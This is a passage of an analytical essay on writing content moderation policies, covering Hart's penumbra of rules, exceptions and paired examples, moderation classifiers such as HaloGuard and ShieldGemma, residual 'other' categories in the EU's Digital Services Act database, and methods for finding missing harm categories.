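The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why rules leave such cases open. In a 1958 essay and in *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car falls within the rule's core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in its "penumbra", where competent speakers can disagree about whether they count as vehicles.

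Hart argued that better drafting can't remove the penumbra. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it comes up. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Even for a short post, 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it quotes someone or names a private person, can combine in more than a million ways. Rules of interpretation don't solve the problem, because they also use general words that someone has to interpret.

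A finite text can still give an answer for every post. The rule "Remove any post that contains the word 'pig'" leaves little to interpret, but it removes the neighbour's post and most posts about farming. Hart accepted that rule-makers can get certainty this way, but only by deciding cases before they know what those cases involve. The claim that no finite text settles every case therefore means that none settles every case acceptably.

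Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected in 1958 that purpose matters even in the core. If local patriots wanted to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial, the truck would plainly be a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. The neighbour's post is similar, because it plainly contains abuse and its purpose is the only reason to leave it up. A policy can make purpose part of the rule, as the exception for quoting does, but annotators then have to infer the purpose from the text, and they can't do that from the onlooker's text.

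### Five ways to place the border

Policy writers have several ways to mark a border of this kind. Each prevents one error and makes another more likely.

| Means | Text added to the harassment rule | Error it prevents | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Harassment means abusing a person or endorsing someone else's abuse." | An annotator flags the neighbour just because the post contains an insult | Annotators disagree about "endorsing" instead, for example over the onlooker's exclamation mark |
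| Listed exception | "You may quote abuse in order to condemn it." | An annotator who knows that the neighbour means well still removes the post, because the rule has no room for it | Users spread the abuse under a token "how awful", and annotators remove a reporter's neutral quotation because it condemns nothing |
| Paired examples | The neighbour's post, marked allowed, beside the fan's, marked forbidden | An annotator stretches the exception to cover the fan | An annotator or model copies an accidental feature, such as the words "Leave her alone" |
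| Order of precedence | "The ban on urging unwanted contact outranks the permission to quote." | Reviewers decide differently when a post condemns the insult and then sends readers after its writer | The ranking also removes a post that quotes the insult and asks readers to send Dana kind messages, if she has asked for no contact at all |
| Referral | "If the poster's attitude is unclear, send the post to a person." | An annotator guesses what the onlooker meant | Reviewers get too many posts, and their decisions never reach the written policy |

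Definitions and exceptions work best when the policy's author already knows the right answer. An order of precedence helps only when two rules apply to the same post. Referring a post helps if the person who receives it can learn more, for example that the onlooker has mocked Dana for weeks, or has the authority to decide what the rule should mean. If reviewers keep disagreeing about posts like the onlooker's, the policy's wording probably needs fixing.

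### What one added sentence changes

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* showed that small edits can make models' verdicts more consistent. *Policy Over Purpose* offers some evidence on whether such edits also make the verdicts more correct. Its 300 posts each contained one of three slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed as a term of pride or affection. At least five annotators from that group judged each post, assuming its author also belonged to the group. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

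Researchers added a sentence to the hate speech policy in ShieldGemma's prompt saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation that the model assigned fell by 0.13 for posts using reclaimed language and by 0.06 for derogatory posts. F1 for recognising posts with reclaimed language rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

The researchers conclude that the exception made the model more lenient without helping it tell the two uses apart. A uniform push towards leniency could still produce the larger fall for reclaimed posts, because probabilities near 1 move less. For example, a push that lowers 0.60 to 0.47 lowers 0.90 only to 0.84. The rise in F1 doesn't show that the model got better at telling the uses apart either, since a system that called every post reclaimed would score 0.74.

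Giving other models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Most of Gemma 2's label changes were corrections, whichever slur the post contained. Llama 3 and WildChat changed labels about as often, but usually for the worse. These are old models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current ones. The experiment still shows why a team should test a new exception both on posts it should allow and on similar posts that should stay forbidden. In a test of reclaimed posts alone, ShieldGemma's extra leniency would have looked like pure improvement.

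Finding such posts takes effort, and *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes software meant to help. In its user study, participants wrote a moderation prompt to allow criticism but filter out personal attacks, slurs and serious unverified allegations. The full version of the software generated test comments, explored comments similar to those the prompt had handled wrongly, and suggested changes to the prompt. A comparison group used a similar interface without these features.

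### Deciding by precedent

Hart also compared rules stated in general words with rules taught by example. A father can tell his son that men and boys must take off their hats in church, or he can take off his own hat and tell the boy to do the same. The boy who learns from the example doesn't know whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. An annotator who sees only the neighbour's post marked "allowed" has the same problem. Seeing the fan's post as well narrows down which details could matter, because both posts contain the same quotation and only the comment differs.

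Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built a moderation system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that relies on labelled precedents instead of a written rule. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises the post's claim, topic and type of expression, and copies out the most suspicious passages.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
3. Each of those cases votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. Cases in which the risk is only implied have higher thresholds.
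4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies to vote, or the leading labels are still tied after a comparison of average similarity, the post goes to a person.

Staff change the policy by relabeling cases or adjusting their thresholds, without retraining a model. The team tested this on posts about hostility between men and women, which posts often express through implication. The highest precision for any risk level was 86.8%, and the highest recall was 90.1%.

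Borders of kind are difficult for this method because the posts on either side are similar. The method may retrieve many of the same precedents for the neighbour's post and the fan's post. Summarising each post's claim and type of expression should help if the summary captures the poster's attitude.

The referral rule also catches unfamiliar posts more reliably than disputed ones. If eight precedents support allowing the onlooker's post and seven support removing it, the system allows it without referring it to a reviewer. A platform could also refer posts with narrow majorities, but this would give its reviewers more work.

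### HaloGuard's two kinds of harmless example

A classifier can learn from paired examples too, if its training data contains enough of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small moderation models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that check users' requests before a chatbot answers. The developers wrote a detailed policy, which they call a constitution, and had language models generate training examples from it. They sorted the examples into three sets:

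| Training set | Examples | Illustration | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 (35%) | A request for help with arson | Missing a harmful request |
| Harmless-boundary | 602,769 (48%) | A question about how fire investigators detect accelerants | Flagging a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one |
| Shared-harmless | 216,137 (17%) | A request for cooking advice | Flagging an ordinary request that isn't close to any forbidden subject |

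The developers call the errors in the last two rows boundary and baseline false positives. They argue that the two need different training data, because a model can't learn from cooking questions why it should answer a question about accelerants, or learn from questions about accelerants what everyday requests look like.

The most important boundary examples come in pairs. For each kind of harmful request, the developers created a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but has a legitimate purpose, such as history, journalism or law enforcement. They also used the same disguises, such as role-play or unusual formatting, on both sides, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat a disguise as a sign of harm. They kept each pair together in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model could have scored well by recognising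 a topic it had already seen.

*HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't include an ablation (a test that removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes), so it can't show whether either harmless set fixes the error it is meant to fix. The closest evidence comes from an early version whose translated training examples were all harmful. That model classified the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. Adding harmless translations reduced the problem, which supports the idea behind the shared-harmless set.

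The smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in South Asian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The developers blame thin coverage and recommend more and cleaner boundary examples for the South Asian languages. Yet boundary examples already made up 55.4% of the South Asian training data, the highest share of any language group. The group of European languages and Hebrew had the lowest share, 44.6%, and also the lowest false positive rate, 16.2%. Many other things differ between these groups, including translation quality, but a large share of boundary examples clearly isn't enough to keep false positives low.

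HaloGuard's benchmark scores are inconclusive. Its smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9 across seven sets of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competitor listed. But the scores listed for Qwen3Guard match those of its strict mode. On ToxicChat, HaloGuard's 83.5 is far above the strict mode's score but only slightly above the loose mode's 82.8. HaloGuard's developers also took realistic phrasing and difficult examples from the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuard and Aegis, so some of its lead may come from training data that resembles the benchmarks in style.

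The developers then reviewed 1,420 of the model's apparent errors against their own constitution. They judged the benchmark's label wrong for 77% of the harmful requests the model had supposedly missed, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Some of these disagreements probably reflect differences in policy, since another company might reasonably forbid such jokes. They judged the label wrong for only 3% of the false positives they reviewed, so even by their own standard, nearly all of those were real model errors.

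It is also unclear what the larger model improves. Its false positive rate is 4.7% and its miss rate is 7.7% in one table, but they are 3.5% and 9.6% in another. The smaller model's rates are 4.3% and 9.5%, so the larger one either catches more harm or raises fewer false alarms, depending on which table is right.

### Do fine subcategories help?

HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. The developers argue that fine divisions improve coverage, because a language model asked for examples of "violence" will keep producing a few typical ones. Fine divisions also make it possible to pair harmful content with harmless counterparts. "Choosing an accelerant" has a counterpart in forensic chemistry, while "violence" has no obvious one. When the model fails, developers can also see which subcategory needs more examples.

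This reasoning is plausible but untested. A direct test would generate the same number of examples from the 46 broad policies and from the 2,940 subcategories, train a model on each set, and compare the models' errors on new boundary cases. Training versions without the boundary set and versions without the shared-harmless set would also provide the missing ablation.

The subcategories are less risky here than in an annotation scheme because nobody has to choose among them. They guide the writing of examples. The trained model chooses from 75 labels that combine a verdict with a category, and the final decision is safe or unsafe. Ji and colleagues found that finer categories were harder for annotators to tell apart. A team can avoid that problem by using fine categories to plan its training data and much coarser ones for the answers.

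### Why does hate speech score higher than impersonation?

Models handle some boundaries much better than others. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 moderation systems on content generated from real platforms' rules. (This benchmark is separate from the PolyGuard model mentioned above.) A language model wrote posts that broke each rule, and the researchers then prompted for minimal edits that would give each post a safe purpose, such as education or satire.

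Kang and colleagues report an average F1 on Instagram's rules of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Averaging their published scores for the 19 systems gives 0.64 and 0.24, so the gap between the two categories is real, although the exact figures are doubtful.

Assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, F1 and the false positive rate (FPR) together determine the share of violations that a system caught:

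recall = F1 × (1 + FPR) ÷ (2 − F1)

The table applies this formula to four of the systems.

| System | Hate speech: caught | Hate speech: safe posts flagged | Identity misrepresentation: caught | Identity misrepresentation: safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard with GPT-4o | 93% | 15% | 35% | 13% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 67% | 16% | 33% | 16% |
| WildGuard | 97% | 31% | 52% | 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 93% | 37% | 61% | 43% |

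The low scores for identity misrepresentation come mainly from missed violations. Lowering the cut-off probably wouldn't help, because the systems that caught more violations also flagged more safe posts. WildGuard and Granite Guardian barely distinguished violations from safe posts.

Kang and colleagues suggest that developers have neglected some risks. LlamaGuard's scores partly support this. Its F1 for identity misrepresentation rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.442 in the fourth, but Meta changed the model's list of harms between versions as well as its training, so the improvement can't be credited to training data alone.

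In some cases the system had no relevant rule. Kang and colleagues ran the systems with their default settings, and ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm. Identity misrepresentation isn't one of them, and both versions of ShieldGemma scored zero on it. More examples of boundary cases wouldn't fix this gap in the policy.

Missing context is another likely cause. The post "It's Dana from the bakery. Message me about your refund." is harmless from Dana's account and fraudulent from a stranger's. A slur is usually visible in the post itself, although the reclaimed slurs show that its meaning can also depend on the author. On code and cybersecurity, Kang and colleagues found that most systems did better on conversations than on single messages, with F1 more than 5% higher on average. But a conversation also includes the chatbot's reply, which may simply make the harm easier to see.

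The boundary may also be unclear in the test itself, because the labels reflect what the prompts asked a language model to write, and a reader may not be able to infer that from a lightly edited post. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same posts to people and to a current model, first with Instagram's rule and then with account details added. If people who know the rule agree only after seeing the account details, context was missing. If they still disagree, the rule or the test label is unclear. If they agree from the text alone and the model fails even with the rule in its prompt, better training is the most likely remedy. For identity misrepresentation, I expect absent rules and missing context to explain much of the gap.

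### Borders that depend on the reader

Whether content is allowed can depend as much on its reader as on its author. OpenAI's teen safety policies, published in March 2026, cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. In several of these categories, allowed and forbidden content differ in kind. For example, a warning about a dangerous online challenge shares most of its vocabulary with an invitation to try it.

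Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, two outside organisations, helped OpenAI decide what the policies should cover and refine the edge cases for evaluating them. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them to their own products. Its announcement includes no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the policies separate allowed from forbidden content.

The same romantic role-play scene may be acceptable for an adult and unacceptable for a 14-year-old. Edge cases in the prompt cannot resolve this difficulty, so the application has to select the right policy before the model reads the text. OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers include age prediction and parental controls. If age prediction mistakes an adult for a teenager, the model may apply the teen policy correctly and still block a scene the adult was allowed to read.

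## What happens to content that fits no category, and do open-ended labels help?

Choosing the right policy for a reader doesn't help with content that no category in the policy covers, such as the post that gives Dana's home address without comment. What happens to that post depends on which answers the reader is allowed to give.

When a post fits no category on a closed list, a careful annotator picks "none", but another may think the post should come down and tick the nearest label, "urging contact". The platform then removes the post for the wrong reason, though the policy's writers would probably have wanted it removed. An "other" label or a free-text box avoids that choice but causes other errors.

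| Label | Resulting error | What a reviewer can find later |
|---|---|---|
| "None" | The address stays up | Almost nothing, because the post sits among all the harmless ones |
| "Urging contact" | The count of calls for contact is too high, and a classifier may learn to flag a shop that posts its own address | The post, but only by rereading everything labelled "urging contact" |
| "Other" | The label doesn't settle whether the post should come down | A smaller pile to read, mixed with anything else annotators put there |
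| "Gives a private person's home address" | As with "other", and the next annotator may use different words | A phrase to search for and count |

Some research projects use lists that force this choice. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), annotators who judge a video harmful must assign it to one of 13 categories and may add a second. If a harmful video fits none of the 13, they have to choose a category that doesn't fit or call the video harmless. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) instead covers the most frequent kinds of harmful content and excludes items that fit several categories without a clear main one. Scores on such a benchmark are weak evidence of how a classifier handles content like Dana's address.

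An "other" label also needs a definition. Even when "other" is available, a strict annotator may choose "none" for a post containing someone's address because it breaks no written rule. A definition such as "may harm the person in a way this list doesn't name" lets annotators use the label without deciding whether the post is forbidden.

### What people do with "all other problems"

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on how people use a residual category when a list is incomplete. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start. They estimated how many of the delays came from each cause in a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes.

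One group saw six named causes and "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six, plus the same residual category. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. People who fully accounted for the missing causes would have moved those causes' entire share to "all other problems". The average estimates, in percent, come from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*.

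| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "Other" with the full share moved | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

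The causes missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39.0% of delays in the full tree, but "other" rose by only 6.2 points. About 16% of the missing share therefore went to "other", and the rest to the causes still listed. With the second pruned tree, about 28% went to "other".

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience also did the task. Their estimate for "other" was 6.0% with the full tree and 21.5% with the first pruned one, when it should have reached 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing causes as ordinary people. But by the same calculation, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for ordinary people. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Its direction matches a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled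 Evidence in Judgment*, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

The estimates alone don't show whether people forgot the missing causes or counted them under other categories, for example by treating a faulty starter as a battery problem. A second study suggests that forgetting played some part. People who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely, which wouldn't have happened if they had only counted the missing causes under other categories.

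The participants in these experiments estimated frequencies from memory; they didn't moderate content. An annotator has the post on the screen and can't forget Dana's address in the same way, but can still file the post under the nearest heading. If annotators used "other" as sparingly as the participants did, the increase in that label would account for only 16% to 41% of the content that a policy had failed to cover. Nobody knows whether they do, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a small number of "other" labels as proof that a list is complete.

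The experiments are probably more relevant to the people who write the category list, because they also have to think of what is missing. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that people judged a fault tree with half its causes deleted to be about as complete as the full tree. A policy team that rereads its categories and notices no gap may therefore have little evidence that the list is complete.

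### The catch-all in the EU's database

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts content must give a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public database. The database doesn't include the content, so the category the platform selects is the main clue to what it acted against. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists 16 categories. The platform must choose exactly one for each statement, and may then add further categories and more specific keywords.

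One of the 16 categories is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". In September 2026, the European Commission listed it as the most reported violation among 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months, ahead of unsafe products and consumer information. The ranking alone doesn't show what share of the statements it made up.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) reports that 99.8% of statements rest on a platform's own terms instead of a law. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites this figure but in places presents it as the share of statements that use this catch-all category, which didn't have its present name in 2024. Platforms record the category in a separate field, so a post that threatens someone can break the platform's terms and still go under "violence".

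Platforms still rely overwhelmingly on their own terms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. It reports that in about 99% of them, the platform had acted on a breach of its terms without an outside complaint.

The Commission changed the categories on 1 July 2025. It added several, including cyber violence and consumer information infringements, and renamed "Scope of platform service" as the present catch-all. It also dropped "pornography or sexualized content" as a separate category. The template in *Data services act SE* (2026), a transparency report by the internet company GlobalConnect, now lists adult sexual material as a sub-category of the catch-all. Unless the platform adds the optional keyword, a removal for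 pornography has the same label as a removal for selling goods the platform doesn't allow. The catch-all may therefore appear to grow between the data from before and after the change, even if platforms' decisions stayed the same.

The catch-all also overlaps with the specific categories. A residual category is normally for content that fits nothing else on the list. But as Ranucci and colleagues point out, any content that a platform's terms prohibit violates those terms. A platform that removes an advertisement for an unsafe product can therefore truthfully choose either the product category or the catch-all, and it has no rule for choosing between them.

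Ranucci and colleagues examined whether the category list itself contributes to vague reporting, which researchers usually attribute to platforms that want to do as little as possible. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, sort passages from 447 policy documents from 31 online services into the categories. Of the 6,225 labels the model assigned, 1,330 (21.4%) were the catch-all, often alongside a specific category such as scams. The model used a separate label, meant for text that no category captured, only 31 times.

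The model had no legal risk to avoid, so its frequent use of the catch-all is weak evidence against blaming the platforms alone. One of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers and agreed with only 12% of its catch-all labels in that sample, so most of the 21.4% may be mistakes. The passages were also rules, and a model's labels for rules don't show how platforms label decisions. The overlap in the published list is much firmer evidence, because anyone can check it by reading the list.

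As a result, the total for the catch-all combines three very different kinds of decisions. Some concern common violations that the Commission placed there, such as adult sexual material. Others would fit a specific category that the platform didn't choose. The rest concern rules that aren't about harm, such as a requirement to verify sellers, for which the list has no category. Only this last group shows a gap in the list, and the label doesn't separate it from the others.

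Platforms must write an explanation of how the content broke their terms. In principle, a reviewer could use these explanations to sort the catch-all statements, but Ranucci and colleagues cite earlier research that found the explanations were often formulaic. If a platform selects the keyword for violations that no other keyword captures, describing the violation is optional.

### A required note beside "other"

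The same database has a field in which the note is compulsory. Platforms must state the type of content they acted on, such as text, image or video, and if they choose "other" they have to describe it. Trujillo and colleagues found that the platforms used this field in very different ways:

- Facebook and Instagram chose "other" in more than 75% of their statements and described all of these as accounts.
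- Pinterest chose "other" in all 169 million of its statements and described 99.7% of them as a "Pin", although a Pin can be an image or a video.
- TikTok chose "other" in 8% of its statements, with inconsistent descriptions. LinkedIn's descriptions were inconsistent too.

The notes from Facebook and Instagram show that the list of content types has no entry for accounts, and a reviewer can count how often the two platforms needed one. Pinterest's note, by contrast, gives the company's own word for a post in place of information that the list could have recorded. TikTok's and LinkedIn's descriptions may contain useful information, but someone has to work out which of them mean the same thing.

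A moderation team could expect similar results from its annotators. If an annotator chooses "other" and adds the note "gives home address", that would help a reviewer, but "bad post" would not. Requiring a note makes a gap in the categories easier to find only if the team also tells annotators what to include, such as what the post does and to whom.

### Turning free text into categories

Free-text labels don't become a category structure by themselves. The usual route has four steps:

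1. An annotator or a model writes one or more short descriptions of each item.
2. A person or a model groups the descriptions that seem to mean the same thing.
3. Someone names each group and writes a definition for it.
4. People check the groups against the original content.

*A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) follows much of this process, though it studies how video creators communicate rather than harmful content. A model answered a fixed set of questions about each video and separately wrote open-ended labels for the video's strategies and themes. One example video received 11 labels. The labels described the same practice in many near-identical phrasings, so the researchers had to group them before they could count or compare them. They made some of the final categories from frequent labels that didn't fit anywhere in their initial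 structure.

Synonyms can hide a category at this stage. Suppose 12 posts reveal where somebody lives, and the annotators describe three as "doxxing", three as "home address", three as "says where she lives" and three as "private location". If the team counts labels before grouping synonyms, and looks only at labels used at least five times, it will miss all 12 posts. This error affects rare harms most, because a common harm split across synonyms still has several frequent labels.

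The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) merged 119 labels from 18 datasets. In one dataset, "counter speech" (replies that oppose hate) counted as non-abusive even when the reply was itself hateful, but the merged scheme counts hateful replies as abusive. A model that grouped labels by name alone would combine "counter speech" from both kinds of dataset, mixing abusive posts with harmless ones.

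A less obvious error occurs when some items get more labels than others. In the video study, a video belongs to a category if any of its labels matches it. Suppose each label has a 2% chance of matching a particular category by mistake, independently of the others. A video with three labels then has about a 6% chance of being wrongly placed in that category, and a video with 11 labels has about a 20% chance (1 − 0.98¹¹). Items that a model describes at length will therefore seem to involve more kinds of harm than items it describes briefly. Asking for a fixed number of labels, or only the most important one, would reduce this effect, but annotators might then leave out the unfamiliar feature that the open question was meant to catch.

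The grouping step adds errors of its own, because the result depends on which descriptions the model treats as similar. The model might put "gives an address" with "shares opening hours" under "business information", which would place Dana's home address in a harmless category. Or it might create a broad "privacy" group that also contains leaked passwords and holiday photos. A model given only the descriptions can't distinguish a bakery's address from a private home's.

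For this reason, people should check the groups by reading the original posts. A useful test is to have annotators who didn't help write the new definitions use them to sort a fresh sample. If the annotators often disagree or leave many posts unsorted, the groups probably need work. Using the same model to write the descriptions, form the groups and check the result is a poor substitute, because the model may repeat a mistake at each step and so appear consistent.

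### The missing experiment

Few studies seem to compare closed and open labels for harmful content directly. The video study used fixed questions to make videos comparable and open questions to discover themes, so it doesn't show which kind produces fewer errors. The case for open labels in moderation rests mainly on reasoning about cases like Dana's address, and on a database whose residual category has worked badly for reasons specific to that database.

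The fault-tree design would suit a direct test. A team would start with a policy that has a category for posting private information and delete that category for some of its annotators. It would assign annotators at random to one of four conditions:

- the full list
- the list without the category
- the list without the category, but with "other" and a required note
- a blank box for free text

All of them would label the same posts. The labels from the full list would show roughly how many posts belong in the deleted category, and the other three conditions would show where those posts went. Suppose annotators with the full list put 50 posts in that category, and those with the "other" label mark 15 of the 50 as "other", 25 as harassment and 10 as harmless. The "other" label would then have caught 30% of the posts that lost their category.

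A reviewer who doesn't know which category is missing should then try to identify it from the labels and notes alone. Fifteen notes that mention an address might be enough, while 15 "other" labels without notes among 300 might not. The team should also compare the time each format takes and the number of errors on posts that the remaining categories cover, because a free-text box could expose more gaps but make ordinary decisions slower and less consistent. Running the same four conditions with language models would cost little, but it wouldn't replace testing human annotators, since models and people can respond differently to the same format.

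## How can one find the categories a policy is missing?

A team looking for gaps in a real policy doesn't know in advance which categories are missing, as it would in an experiment that deletes one on purpose. The fault-tree studies suggest that rereading the policy's list of categories will reveal little, so the team needs something from outside the list, such as real content, descriptions by people who have never seen the categories, or a new way of sorting the definitions.

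### Mapping real cases

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) presents Policy Projector, a tool that plots examples of a language model's behaviour on a two-dimensional map, with similar texts close together. A policy writer can then define "concepts", named groups of cases such as "medical advice", and write rules about them. One rule might require the model to leave out any endorsement when it summarises medical advice.

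A cluster of cases with no concept attached may mean that the policy is missing a category. In the paper's invented example, a policy writer notices a cluster of texts about disputed territories whose nearest concepts are "weapons" and "terrorism". The tool can also use a language model to suggest concepts that the existing ones don't cover.

Twelve Apple employees who worked on AI safety policy tried the tool in one-hour sessions. They wrote policy for a hypothetical feature that summarises emails and text messages, using 400 messages from people who had deliberately written problematic content. They first spent five minutes looking for gaps in a list of harm categories they had all seen at work. Eight drew on incidents from their jobs that had already revealed gaps, while the other four considered the list comprehensive. They then spent five minutes with the tool, and all twelve found further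 gaps. By the end they had written 24 policies and defined 31 concepts of their own.

The study can't show how much the map contributed. All participants used the list first and the tool second, so the extra time alone might have produced more ideas. The tool also came with 400 messages, and reading them in a plain table might have helped just as much. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw reliable conclusions about outcomes without a controlled comparison. They didn't test whether the 24 policies reduced errors.

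Many of the gaps involved existing categories rather than missing ones. One participant wanted to block obscenities only on children's devices, which adds a condition to an existing category. Another wanted to change the feature's action on threats from blocking them to summarising them with a warning, because the recipient may need to know about the danger.

The researchers tested the concept suggestions more strictly, using a method similar to the fault-tree experiments. They took 338 conversations labelled with 18 categories of harm, hid eight of the categories, and checked whether the tool would suggest them. They repeated this with five different sets of hidden categories. On average, one run recovered 40% of the hidden categories and three runs together recovered 72.5%. A run took about a minute and cost 13 cents.

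If every hidden category had the same independent 40% chance of appearing in each run, three runs would have recovered 78% of them. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some categories were consistently harder to find. The tool repeatedly missed adult content and conspiracy theories, possibly because it was prompted to find harms and these seemed less harmful than violence or threats. Most categories in the test had close to 20 examples each, whereas a category missing from a real policy may have only one or two among thousands of posts.

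### Building a list from complaints

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, started without a list. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and had a small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, select 575,000 that described harms from AI. These posts are complaints about AI systems, not violations of a content policy, but the same method could sort either. After summarising each post, the model built the categories in three stages:

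1. **Extract.** It listed the concepts in each summary, such as "API token leaks". There were nearly five per post on average.
2. **Merge.** It combined the concepts in batches of 200, removing duplicates and rewordings, until 43,000 remained.
3. **Organise.** The researchers gave it the 20,000 most common concepts in a single prompt, and it arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Each subcategory has a definition that separates it from its neighbours.

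The last stage discards the 23,000 least common concepts, where a rare harm is most likely to appear. The model may also have split or merged some harms to make the list more even. Eleven of the 12 categories have exactly four subcategories and the other has three, although the prompt allowed two to eight.

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit list with the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts compiled from published frameworks. Two researchers judged that it fully covered 13 risks, partly covered eight and missed three. The missing risks included concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. A few posts discussed these subjects, but not enough to form a category.

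The Reddit list, in turn, contains harms that the MIT list lacks:

- grief when a company withdraws an AI companion
- unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms
- the use of people's data to train AI without their consent
- the extra work that employees face when managers adopt AI too early

Over 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person posting, whereas experts also consider slow changes to society, which helps explain the difference. Rowe and colleagues conclude that their method reliably finds all well-documented harms that users commonly encounter. They may be right about these everyday harms, but their list misses or only partly covers 11 of the 24 MIT risks, so it can't replace the experts' list.

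The method's main advantage is speed. Posts about companion grief surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The surges were visible within days, while revising an expert list can take months or years.

The filter that selected the posts may have missed more harms than its reported recall suggests. Researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. Those figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts described a harm. But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted, so recall calculated from equal samples understates the share of harms it missed. If 2% of the roughly five million rejected posts described harms, the filter missed about 100,000, and its recall was nearer 80%. This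 estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single post. The misses matter because the filter may reject harms that don't fit its definition of AI harm, and a search for missing categories is meant to find those.

The finished categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers checked the model's labels on 60 posts and agreed only 71.7% of the time on whether all, some or none of a post's labels were right. After settling their differences, they judged 89.2% of the labels correct. They didn't report how many correct labels the model had left out.

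Open labelling can also quickly check an existing list. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) describes a model that used its own words to label 96 mentions of AI risk from company reports, without seeing the project's ten fixed categories. No major theme was missing from the list. However, the mentions came from passages that already carried risk labels, so a risk that the annotators had overlooked could not appear. The sample was also small enough that a theme making up 2% of mentions would be absent about 14% of the time.

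### What developers expect and what goes wrong

Reports of actual harm can show whether a list reflects its writers' preoccupations. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 460,000 Hugging Face model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models. They compared the risks in these cards with those in the MIT repository and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports. The table gives the share of risks or incidents in five of their seven categories.

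| Category | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, which made up 81% of the risks they described but 51% of the incidents. They paid little attention to malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. A policy based only on their concerns might have lacked detailed rules about fraud.

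The percentages measure how much attention each risk gets more than how often the harm occurs. The developers' column counts repeated statements, and 96% of the cards' risk sections were exact copies of others. The incident column depends on what journalists report, and they are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a gradual loss of jobs. Rao and colleagues therefore don't treat the researchers' interest in slow social harms as a mistake.

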